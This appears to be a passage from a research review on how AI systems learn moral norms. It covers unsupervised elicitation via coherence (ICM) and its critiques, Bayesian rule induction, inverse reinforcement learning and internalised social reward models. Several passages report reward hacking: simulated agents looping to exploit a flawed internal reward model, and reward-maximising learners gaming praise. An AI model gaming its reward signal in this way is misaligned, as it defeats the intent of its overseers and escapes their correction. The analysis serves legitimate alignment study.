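The first labelling scores highest. The second is the most predictable, because a run of identical labels is easy for a model to continue, but it contradicts itself by labelling both A and B false. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The third labelling has no contradictions, but a ban on phone calls makes it hard to predict that loud music is acceptable.

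The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so with thousands of claims ICM has to search:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Claims with a logical link to labelled ones are more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the clashing pair and choose the one with the best score.
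5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually declines.
6. Return to step 2.

The fifth step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand rounds. When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model, which means training it further with the labels as the correct answers.

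The repairs are needed because the penalty for contradictions is small. When α is 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.94 to 0.90. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions.

They reported that fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for the correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On a test of judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

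Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA had used the correct answers, because it required any two responses with the same correct label to get the same label. If the model was sure about one response, the rule could fill in the labels of the others. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness data, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

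A simpler method feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples and enforces consistency, but doesn't directly maximize how well the labels predict each other. It closed 83–100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correct ones. Even a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, since they show the model what the task looks like. So some of ICM's success probably has little to do with coherence.

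### Tests on moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They ran it on the base versions of four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. Base versions have only learned to predict text. The researchers compared ICM's labels with the answers of the same base models and of the chat versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants.

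The moral cases came from two collections, Norm Bank and ETHICS. Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers on everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how it was assembled from existing datasets to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions. One of those datasets was part of ETHICS, so the two tests overlap.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset from more than 130,000 scenarios. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them, other workers labelled them again, and the researchers discarded those on which workers disagreed too much. The researchers deliberately left out moral dilemmas. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it.

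On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for all four models. Without ICM, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had been only slightly better than chance, and that of Llama-3.1-70B had scored about 75%. ICM also beat the chat models. On ETHICS, Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 items from each of four parts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

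| Part | What the model judges | Base model | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | about 58% | about 80% |
| Justice | Whether a claim about fair treatment is reasonable | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant | 52% | 60% |

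Mistral rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense items, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian ones. Llama-3.1-70B reached 94% on deontology and justice, and rose from 76% to 82% on utilitarian items.

The deontology items are the most relevant to how rules relate. In some of them, one person asks another to do something and the other gives an excuse. If someone asks you to walk their dog, "it had a walk half an hour ago" is a good excuse, but "the neighbours don't walk theirs" is a poor one. To label such items correctly, a model has to recognize which facts suspend an obligation, which the similarity measures couldn't show. However, ICM only labels each excuse as good or poor, so someone would still have to work out a general rule for which kinds of excuse are good.

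Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people, but the items only ask which of two events is more pleasant for the person involved. In one pair, the narrator plays hide-and-seek with a little brother, who either giggles every time or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The results may be weak because such preferences are hard to infer from the answers to other items. If you know that someone prefers the giggling to the nap, you still know little about whether they would rather lose their keys or miss a bus.

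The researchers also compared ICM with fine-tuning on human labels. On Norm Bank, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels beat ICM's raw labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts. The two methods aren't quite comparable, because the researchers say the human-label method started from chat models and the ICM method from base models.

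A third test measured social bias. It combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%.

This test suits ICM unusually well because the correct answer for a given right is the same for every group, and labels that treat all groups alike are also very easy to predict. If a model affirms a right for most groups, the search will tend to correct the exceptions, even if the model understands human rights no better than before. Some of the errors may also not be prejudice. A model could reasonably deny that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country if it reads the claim as a description of current practice. The error rates did fall when the claims said "should have the right"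 instead of "have the right".

### What the accuracy figures measure

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that ICM brings out considerable moral reasoning ability in base models. The evidence more clearly supports the narrower conclusion that base models contain a lot of information about which everyday acts English-speaking crowdworkers call wrong, and that ordinary prompts don't retrieve all of it.

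ICM searches without moral labels, but its results are still scored by their agreement with human labels. Those labels record common opinion among particular people, which is different from a justified rule. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked Indian annotators to judge the commonsense items, the annotators matched the official answers 93.9% of the time. Mistral's 96% was on a different sample, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a model that agrees with the official answers more often than thoughtful people elsewhere do has probably learned the opinions of the particular group that gave those answers.

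Some of the test items may also have been in the models' training text. ETHICS and Norm Bank were online years before the four models appeared, and many of the longer ETHICS scenarios came from a popular Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong. Wen and colleagues addressed the same concern about their own tests by pointing out that the base models scored close to chance without ICM. This is weak evidence against memorization, because ICM is supposed to retrieve information that a simple prompt misses, which could include memorized answers. OLMo2's training data are public, so someone could search them for the test items.

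Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with base models that saw no examples, with chat models and with fine-tuning on human labels, but not with base models that saw a few randomly labelled examples. That baseline accounted for much of the gain that Shrivastava and colleagues found. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the rise from 65% to 86% comes from coherence and how much from the model learning what the question is.

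### When a coherent labelling is wrong

The check for contradictions can't rule out a labelling that is coherent but wrong. If every label in the best labelling of claims A, B and C were reversed, so that phone calls and loud music were both fine, there would still be no contradiction. Only the model's expectations, which come from its training text, count against the reversed labelling. Those expectations can be quite robust. When Wen and colleagues started the search with all its initial labels wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

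In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of why labelling by coherence works. They argue that the pretrained model already contains the supervision, and that searching for coherence makes better use of it. Their main theorem covers learners that have some correct labels and avoid labellings that are improbable under a prior (a set of initial expectations). The accuracy guarantee is best when the prior is closest to the process that generates the correct answers. A model trained on vast amounts of text may approximate that process well for arithmetic, but for ethics it approximates what people have written about right and wrong, including any mistakes most of them made.

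Qiu and colleagues connect this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches by revising principles and judgments about cases until they agree. Philosophers have long worried that beliefs which support only each other are circular, and ICM has a version of this problem. In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.76 to claims B and C both being true, 0.19 to both being false, and 0.025 to each mixed case. "Both true" is therefore four times as probable as "both false". But ICM scores only how well each label can be predicted from the other. If one claim is true, the other is true with probability 0.97, and if one is false, the other is false with probability 0.88. Multiplying over the two labels gives 0.94 for "both true" and 0.78 for "both false", so the advantage shrinks from a factor of 4 to 1.2. Qiu and colleagues study a score that multiplies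 the probability of the first label on its own by that of the second given the first, which keeps the full factor of 4.

A model may also have several coherent outlooks to choose from. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran ICM separately for people from different countries and for American political groups. They gave a model the resulting labels as examples and asked it to predict each group's majority answers to new survey questions. For the political groups, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples were real survey answers. The model's accuracy was also about eight percentage points higher with coherent examples than with less coherent ones that were equally accurate. Coherence therefore seems to help a model learn an outlook, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the Democratic and Republican outlooks.

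If nobody specifies a group, the labels may follow the most prominent pattern, as Farquhar and colleagues predicted. To address this, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, grouped similar pairs of statements and adjusted each group separately to remove distracting features before looking for truth. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that the problem persists in a range of methods. When the task was to label political statements by factual accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

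Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen. The methods were about as confident about the political claims, which had no agreed answer, as about the maths. They tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, not ICM, and they acknowledge that the mixture was artificial. Still, a robot that is as confident about who should give way in a corridor as it is about arithmetic would be hard to correct.

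Testing on ETHICS can't reveal this problem, because its creators removed the disputed cases. The closest thing to a test on real dilemmas is an informal report in the comments on the LessWrong post that announced ICM. A reader who had been replicating the method described running it on a collection of everyday dilemmas and asking the system to explain its labels. The system had separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertive, risky action out of duty. That may be the main way the dilemmas differ, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

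Human answers can reveal that a coherent labelling is wrong. Nigeria was one of the countries for which ICM did worst in the study by Mahbub and colleagues. They added four real survey answers to the questions on which the model was least certain, then ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than thirty percentage points, to 70%, even though the coherence score fell. The size of the gain is uncertain because they used a single random seed. The choice of questions seems to have mattered a good deal, since human answers to randomly chosen questions brought accuracy to only 42%.

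## Inferring unwritten rules from what people do and punish

A newcomer to a town can learn many of its rules without asking anyone. If people walk around a small lawn when cutting across would save half a minute, there may well be a rule against walking on it, and if a stranger shouts at someone for cutting across, there almost certainly is one. This evidence comes from the community itself, unlike the general opinions a language model picks up from its training text, and it can reveal rules that nobody there has written down.

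### Working out the rule about the lawn

Bayesian rule induction does this with probabilities. The observer needs:

- a set of candidate rules, such as "keep off the lawn" and "keep off the lawn on Sundays";
- a prior, or starting probability, for each candidate, usually higher for simpler rules;
- a likelihood, which is the probability of what the observer sees if a given rule is in force, including acts that comply, acts that don't, and other people's reactions.

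The prior has to favour simple rules because countless complicated ones fit the same evidence. For example, until someone in a green hat appears, "Keep off the lawn unless you are wearing a green hat" fits the evidence as well as "Keep off the lawn" does.

With a single candidate rule, the updated belief, or posterior, is

P(rule | evidence) = P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) / [P(evidence | rule) × P(rule) + P(evidence | no rule) × P(no rule)].

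Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.05 that a rule forbids walking on the lawn. Without a rule, each passer-by would cut across with probability 0.2. Twenty people pass and none crosses. If there were no rule, this would happen with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. If there were a rule and everyone obeyed it, this would happen with probability 1. The posterior probability of a rule is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0115), or about 0.82.

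Few rules get perfect compliance, and the result depends a good deal on how much disobedience the observer expects:

| Chance that each person crosses despite the rule | Belief in the rule after twenty people keep off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.05 |

In the last row people cross as often with the rule as without it, so watching them teaches the observer nothing.

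An observer who assumes perfect compliance would also drop their belief in the rule to zero after seeing a single person on the grass. If the observer assumes 5% disobedience instead, one crossing among the twenty lowers the belief from 0.62 to 0.26.

How bystanders react to that person matters even more. Suppose a bystander objects half the time when somebody breaks a rule, and 2% of the time when there is no rule. An objection then raises the belief that there is a rule from 0.26 to 0.90, while no objection lowers it to 0.15. So seeing nineteen people keep off and one get scolded is better evidence of a rule than seeing twenty people keep off. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a sanction points to the offending act, while compliance only narrows down the candidate rules.

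### Learning the rules of an orchard

The lawn example has one candidate rule and an invented crossing rate. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, applied the same reasoning to a simulated community with 68 candidate rules. They built it from parts of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. The agents gather apples, which grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

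The candidate rules were 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Some were sensible, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, or cleaning the river if you are a cleaner and it is more than 30% dirty. Others were pointless, such as never moving while facing north. Every rule had a prior of 0.05, so the preference for simplicity came only from a limit on how many conditions a rule could have.

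Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan derived the crossing rate from the agents' rewards rather than inventing one. The learner assumes that the other agents already know and obey a shared set of norms while pursuing their own rewards. For each candidate norm, it calculates how valuable each possible action would be to another agent if that norm were in force, and treats more valuable actions as more likely. An agent that walks past a ripe apple gives up a reward, which is evidence that a norm forbids taking it.

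A simplified calculation with the study's own settings shows how this works. An apple is worth 1, breaking a prohibition subtracts 1, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If all other consequences are ignored, an agent choosing whether to take an apple would leave it with probability 0.27 without a norm against taking it. With the norm, the penalty would cancel the apple's value, and the probability would be 0.5. Each apple the learner sees left on the tree therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 1.86. The learner needs ten such observations to raise its belief in the norm from 0.05 to above 0.95, the level at which it began to obey.

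In the main experiment, a Bayesian learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps of the game, whereas earlier agents that learned by trial and error had needed millions. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian learner, because it started with a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones, could see everything the other agents did, and had a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard worked.

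The learner often failed to infer the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, and its average belief in that norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such obligation.

The program also learned too many norms, which was a bigger problem. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of roughly thirteen. More experience made this worse, as the share had been 47% a quarter of the way through. Some of the spurious norms merely overlapped with real ones. The program updated its belief in each candidate separately, so it couldn't discount evidence that another norm already explained.

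Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because it had never seen anyone do so. In fact, the cleaners had kept the river from getting that dirty. An agent that obeyed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

### Passing the rules on

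Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms would outlast the agents that taught them. They started with six agents, three of them experienced, and replaced each one that died with a novice that looked the same. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since the rule applied to everyone and a novice could learn it by watching any of the other five.

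Obligations died out, even when agents lived for 600 steps. They applied to particular roles, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. The way agents handled uncertainty also suited prohibitions better. Every ten steps, each agent redrew the set of norms it would follow, selecting each norm with a probability equal to its belief in that norm. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in a duty that took thirty steps would need to draw it three times in a row to finish, which happens about half the time. When it stopped partway, the other agents also lost an example to learn from.

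In a last experiment, three novices started with no experienced agents to learn from. They tried out norms they were unsure of, took each other's compliance as evidence, and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms had no function, and a ban on moving while facing east was among the most common. If one agent happens to keep still while facing east, the others become slightly more likely to think there is a rule against moving, and then to follow it.

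Nobody punished anyone in these experiments. Instead, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave the agents a built-in penalty for breaking any norm they believed in, and they acknowledge that this sets aside the question of motivation. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, learn from sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's study therefore covers how agents learn what the norms are, but not why they follow them. It represents norms in more detail than any similarity score could, since they have conditions and deadlines and apply only to some agents.

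### Why people infer narrow rules

People face a similar problem with much less data. Adults tell a child not to break promises and not to hit. These examples fit a narrow rule against doing such things oneself, but they also fit a general duty to prevent anyone from doing them. Most people learn the narrow rule. Some psychologists attribute this to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that learners infer the narrow rule through good statistical reasoning from the examples they see.

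Their explanation relies on the "size principle", which the philosopher Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without telling you which it is. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence with a ten-sided die. If the friend has one die of each size, the probability is about 83% that it is the six-sided die and about 0.2% that it is the ten-sided one.

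Rules can be nested in the same way. Suppose there are ten ways to cause some harm and ten ways to let it happen. A narrow rule forbids only the first ten, and a wide rule forbids all twenty. If an adult picks examples of violations at random, each way of causing the harm has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the wide one. After three examples, all of them ways of causing the harm, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1.

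In the experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants who had seen only harmful acts didn't count a failure to prevent the same harm as a violation. Participants extended the rule to omissions only if the examples had included omissions.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants inferred a narrow rule from a single example, even though one example favours it by only 2 to 1 in the calculation above. People must therefore already have a prior that favours narrow rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learned this prior from the rules they had met before, most of which were about acts, rather than being born with it.

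Nichols's later book *Rational rules* extends this kind of explanation to the belief that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. May thinks the theory covers only part of moral learning. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and people learn about those too. Adults also rarely spell out the exceptions to a rule. May suspects that children learn the exception for white lies partly from seeing that nobody gets punished for them, and partly from not feeling very hurt when someone tells them one.

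The size principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations, but they may not be, because acts are easier to notice than omissions. Readers in a library glare at a robot that talks, but they are unlikely to glare at one that fails to report a smell of smoke, because they don't know that it smelled anything. Even a robot that reasoned perfectly from those glares would learn to keep quiet and never learn its duty to raise the alarm.

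### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same observations but looks for a reward function instead of a rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour, and the inverse version asks which rewards would make the observed behaviour sensible. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, a study from the University of Washington, used a version that works roughly like this:

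1. Start with a neural network that assigns arbitrary rewards to situations.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the policy and the people end up in each situation.
4. Adjust the network to raise the reward of situations that people reach more often than the policy does, and to lower the reward of those they reach less often.
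5. Repeat until the policy behaves much like the people.

The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 110 identified as Latino and 190 as White. They played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens for 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef, secretly a computer program, had to walk far to fetch its own and sometimes called for help. Participants could pass it an onion across a counter, but this took time, so they earned fewer points.

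In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

Oliveira and colleagues trained one agent on the play of Latino participants and another on the play of White participants. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the first agent learned a reward of 0.27 for the other chef having an onion, and the second learned 0.08. The first agent still valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the second did in all six rearranged versions of the kitchen.

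They then moved the agents to a task with money instead of onions. At each step, an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Its own income roughly covered its expenses, while the poorer agent's income covered only about a fifth of its expenses. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever it had money, a penalty of 1 whenever it ran out, and a reward of either 0.27 or 0.08 whenever the poorer agent had money. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps each, the agent with the Latino participants' value donated more often. In the published examples, both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the poorer agent had nothing.

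The difference between the agents did carry over to a new task, but mostly because of choices the researchers made by hand. They decided that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource", and that "onions in pot" should become "I have the resource". After that, the two agents differed only in the numbers 0.27 and 0.08, so it is unsurprising that the one that gained more from helping helped more. Oliveira and colleagues didn't have people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there too.

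It is also unclear how far the numbers reflect culture. About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and the groups also differed in political orientation. Oliveira and colleagues say both characteristics influenced behaviour and might deserve further study. Sharing also changed quickly. In a second round, participants took the harder kitchen, and a randomly chosen half received help. Those people shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others barely changed. The agents learned only from the first round, so their supposed cultural value was a level of sharing that briefly receiving help could roughly double.

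*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a method that tries to separate what each chef wants for itself from how much it cares about its teammate. This is useful because a chef may pass an onion out of care for its teammate or just because it is standing next to the counter. Once the method has estimated both, a designer can set the level of altruism directly. In a similar cooking game, this produced helpful partners even from demonstrations of antisocial play.

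Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, so it can mistake a rule for a preference. An agent that uses it to learn from people who keep off the lawn may conclude that they dislike grass. The agent will then keep off the lawn too, but it will cut across when it is in enough of a hurry, and it may avoid grass even in parks where everyone sits on it. The Bayesian learner can make the opposite mistake. If it underestimates how much people dislike grass, it will infer a prohibition where there is only a preference.

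### Habit, convenience and coordination

Neither method can tell obligation from other causes of the same behaviour unless some evidence distinguishes them. Suppose the observer of the lawn also considers that the grass may be too muddy to walk on, and gives this a prior of 0.10, against 0.05 for the rule and 0.85 for neither. Mud and a perfectly obeyed rule would both keep everyone off, so mud remains twice as probable as the rule however many people keep off. After twenty people have done so, the probability of mud is 0.63 and that of the rule is 0.31. Further observations of this kind can never raise the probability of the rule above a third.

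The figure of 0.82 in the original example was high partly because mud was left out. Real observers always leave something out, so they can mistake other motives for norms. In the orchard, the agents never moved beside a filthy river, but their reasons had nothing to do with a norm. The kitchen has a milder form of this problem because Oliveira and colleagues paid participants a flat fee. Giving away an onion lost them only points, and some may have shared because they didn't care about the score. The researchers also cite a finding that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when it is presented as a local custom of gift-giving, so the same people can seem to have different values depending on what they think they are doing.

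Watching people when other explanations don't apply helps show whether they are following a rule. If they still walk round the lawn in a dry summer, mud isn't the reason, and if even people who are late for a train walk round it, habit is less likely. Coordination is harder to rule out, because once most people stand on the right of an escalator, everyone has a selfish reason to do the same, whether or not anyone thinks standing on the left is wrong.

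Sanctions are the best evidence of an unwritten rule, because people don't usually scold each other for stepping in mud or breaking a personal habit. If commuters scold someone for standing on the left of an escalator, standing on the right is a norm, even if it began as a convenience. But an observer sees a sanction only when somebody breaks the rule.

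## Learning from a caregiver's approval and keeping the lesson

The observers of the lawn and the orchard learned by watching others. Children also learn from reactions to their own conduct, such as a parent's smile when they share a toy or frown when they grab one. The simplest social case has one learner and one caregiver, who approves or disapproves of what the learner does.

Reinforcement learning works well in this case as long as the caregiver stays. But many children keep sharing when no adult is in the room. This is an example of internalisation, which means continuing to follow a norm when nobody is present to reward or punish. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no incentive to keep sharing once the reward that taught it to share is gone.

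### When the caregiver leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a small simulation of the problem. They extended the Markov decision process with an indicator P, which is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, and a social reward Rₛ, which the learner can receive only when P is 1. The environment also gives a reward, Rₑ, and the learner tries to maximise the discounted sum of U = Rₑ + Rₛ.

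The world is a 5×5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. An episode lasts 20 steps, and at each step the agent can turn on the spot or move forward one square. Moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045. When the agent reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the program draws a new grid. The environment has no reward for reaching the square, so the square matters to the agent only because the caregiver approves of it.

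Suppose the square is four moves away. Ignoring the small discount, the agent loses 0.18 in reward by walking there and gains 0.4 from the caregiver, a net gain of 0.22. Without the caregiver, it would only lose the 0.18, so the best policy is never to move forward.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes. The agent had been improving steadily, but it soon stopped reaching the square. A second agent, whose caregiver stayed, kept improving until its performance was close to the best possible. The learning algorithm worked correctly in both cases. The first agent adapted to its new rewards, just as the library robot would start talking if readers stopped glaring.

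One could avoid this by switching off learning when the caregiver leaves. The agent would then keep its habits but couldn't adjust them to a new place.

### An internal model of the caregiver's reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner instead gave the agent a second neural network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward. They call it the internal social reward model, and its prediction, Rᵢ, replaces the social reward when the caregiver is absent:

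U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

The agent learns from the caregiver when P is 1, because the last term is then zero, and from its own prediction when P is 0, because the middle term is then zero.

The agent stores the rewards it receives while the caregiver is present. From these, a network learns to predict the reward for a given action in a given situation by reducing its squared error. Most of the stored rewards are zero, so the network could reach a low error without learning which actions earn rewards. If one step in ten earned 0.4, for example, always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of only 0.016. The researchers therefore trained the network on balanced batches that included a fair share of the rare nonzero rewards.

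With this model, the agent kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left, as often as the agent whose caregiver had stayed. The result is an average over ten runs.

In a harder test, agents trained with a caregiver for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, then spent another 6,000 episodes without a caregiver in grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored them by the reward the caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes. The agent with the internal model did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning. It did about as well as an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards, although ten runs are too few to show that the two were equal.

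The internal model helps here because its task is simpler than the policy's. The policy has to produce a whole route, which any new obstacle can change. The model only evaluates one move at a time, and a move onto a green square looks much the same however many obstacles there are. The model can therefore be accurate in a new room before the policy is, and the agent can use it to learn the new routes.

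But this test suited the model well because the green square meant the same thing everywhere, while moral lessons often depend on circumstances. A robot that had learned to predict readers' glares accurately on ordinary days would probably still predict a glare for shouting during a fire.

The model also needs enough data. Each doubling of the number of rewards it was trained on cut its error about tenfold. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, but reached the square less and less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the faulty model scored highly. This is reward hacking of the agent's own internal signal, with no caregiver left to correct it.

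Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit to it of one more piece of feedback is smaller than the burden of providing it. They acknowledge that the learner can hardly estimate that benefit itself, because it doesn't know what it will face later. They suggest that cultural evolution might set the length of childhood instead.

### A lesson about helping

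In the last experiment, the caregiver gave the agent a social reward only when a second player reached its goal, the green square. A boulder blocked that player's only path, but the agent could pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere.

After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent soon stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model kept helping in grids it had not seen. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" people feel when they are generous. The comparison overstates the result, because the internal model had learned that reward follows when the other player reaches a green square, and nothing in the training separated concern for that player from a preference for seeing it there.

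These toy worlds have 25 squares and one caregiver, who sees everything, never makes a mistake and rewards exactly the intended outcome. After the caregiver leaves, the only reward competing with the lesson is a small penalty for moving. Stronger competing rewards could change the result. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), later training that rewarded only task completion reversed conduct learned from people unless the program also replayed the old experience.

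*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption of a reliable caregiver, though it isn't a direct follow-up. Its agent receives feedback from several evaluators, some of whom may be misleading. The agent uses a second, much rarer signal only to check how far to trust each evaluator. The internal social reward model has no such check, so it would learn a caregiver's mistakes just as it learns everything else the caregiver teaches.

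### Praise as a message

The caregiver in the grid gives no reward until the agent reaches the square. Human teachers rarely wait that long. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied how people use praise and blame. In one example, a dog owner wants her dog, Fido, to follow a path to the house and stay out of the flower beds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. She means "yes, that way". But if Fido wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

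This incentive can be strong. Suppose a biscuit is worth 1, a step back earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. When Fido is one step from the door, going in earns one last biscuit and ends the game. Stepping back and forward forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. If his owner scolds him for each step back, and each scolding is worth −0.5, the loop is still worth about 2.1. Fido does better by going in only if each scolding is worth less than about −0.71.

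Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such loops. In the first experiment, 39 participants watched cartoon dogs take single steps on a 3×3 grid. The correct route followed two edges of the grid to a house, and the other four squares were a garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

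Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop a reward-maximising dog would exploit. One loop goes three steps along the correct route, then cuts through the garden back to the start. A dog that walked it would have earned a net reward of 1.20 on average, despite the punishments for entering the garden. Participants had two main styles of teaching. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which makes the loop even easier to find.

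People might not notice the problem until a dog exploits it. In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues had 180 participants train a dog that actually learned from their feedback, and paid them a bonus based on how well it did alone. Each dog ran one of six learning programs. Four were designed to maximise the feedback. The other two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted, using the same kind of Bayesian inference as the observer of the lawn. One of these two started with 2,592 equally likely ways to behave on the grid and updated their probabilities after each response.

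Participants kept every kind of dog on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to enter the house. The others, which maximised reward, walked about on the path because participants continued to praise them there. The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed the dogs' random exploration, and when they replaced the pictures of dogs with pictures of children. In simulations, the reward-maximising dogs did learn the whole task when the teacher rewarded only entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards.

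Learners seem to share this understanding of feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, report that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. (Punishment can also inform bystanders.)

This is a serious problem for the internal social reward model. A perfect model of Fido's owner would predict a biscuit for every step towards the house, so Fido would go on walking back and forth after she had left. More data would make the prediction more accurate and so reinforce this behaviour. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise a version of this problem in their helping task. A real caregiver would probably praise the agent for moving the boulder, and unless the agent reasoned further about why, it would conclude that moving boulders was the goal.

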